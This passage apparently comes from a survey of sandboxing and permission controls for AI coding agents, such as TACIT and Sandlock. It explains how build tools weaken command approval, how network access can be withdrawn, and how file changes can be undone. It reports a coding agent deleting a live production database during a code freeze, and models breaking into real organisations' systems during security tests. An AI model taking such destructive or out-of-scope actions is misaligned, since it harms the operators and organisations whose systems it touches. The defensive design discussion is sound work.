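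TACIT can let an agent run approved external commands, but its guarantees do not cover what those commands do. Odersky and colleagues suggest approving specific safe commands, such as Scala's build tool, `sbt`, and recommend an additional sandbox where security is critical. Build tools are not obviously safe, however, because they run instructions from the project's files, which a coding agent can often edit.

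Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards often does not. Sandlock lets the application detect when the tests start and withdraw network access then. A user who sets one policy for the whole session has to either allow network access throughout or approve it again for every installation.

Users often find it easiest to grant an agent too much access, because they do not know in advance which sites or files it will need, and every refusal interrupts the work. General network access is an especially broad grant, because an agent can use a connection against any machine the connection reaches, whatever the operator intended it for. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

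Narrower grants still leave an agent with the authority its task requires. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a live production database during a code freeze. Read-only access would have prevented the loss, but an agent that has to update a database needs write access, and it can do damage with that access even without an attacker.

For some of these mistakes, undoing the action is more practical than forbidding it. Sandlock can keep an agent's file changes in a separate copy until the user accepts or discards them, so a mistaken deletion need not be permanent. It cannot do the same for network requests, and Ben could not take back an email his agent had already sent.
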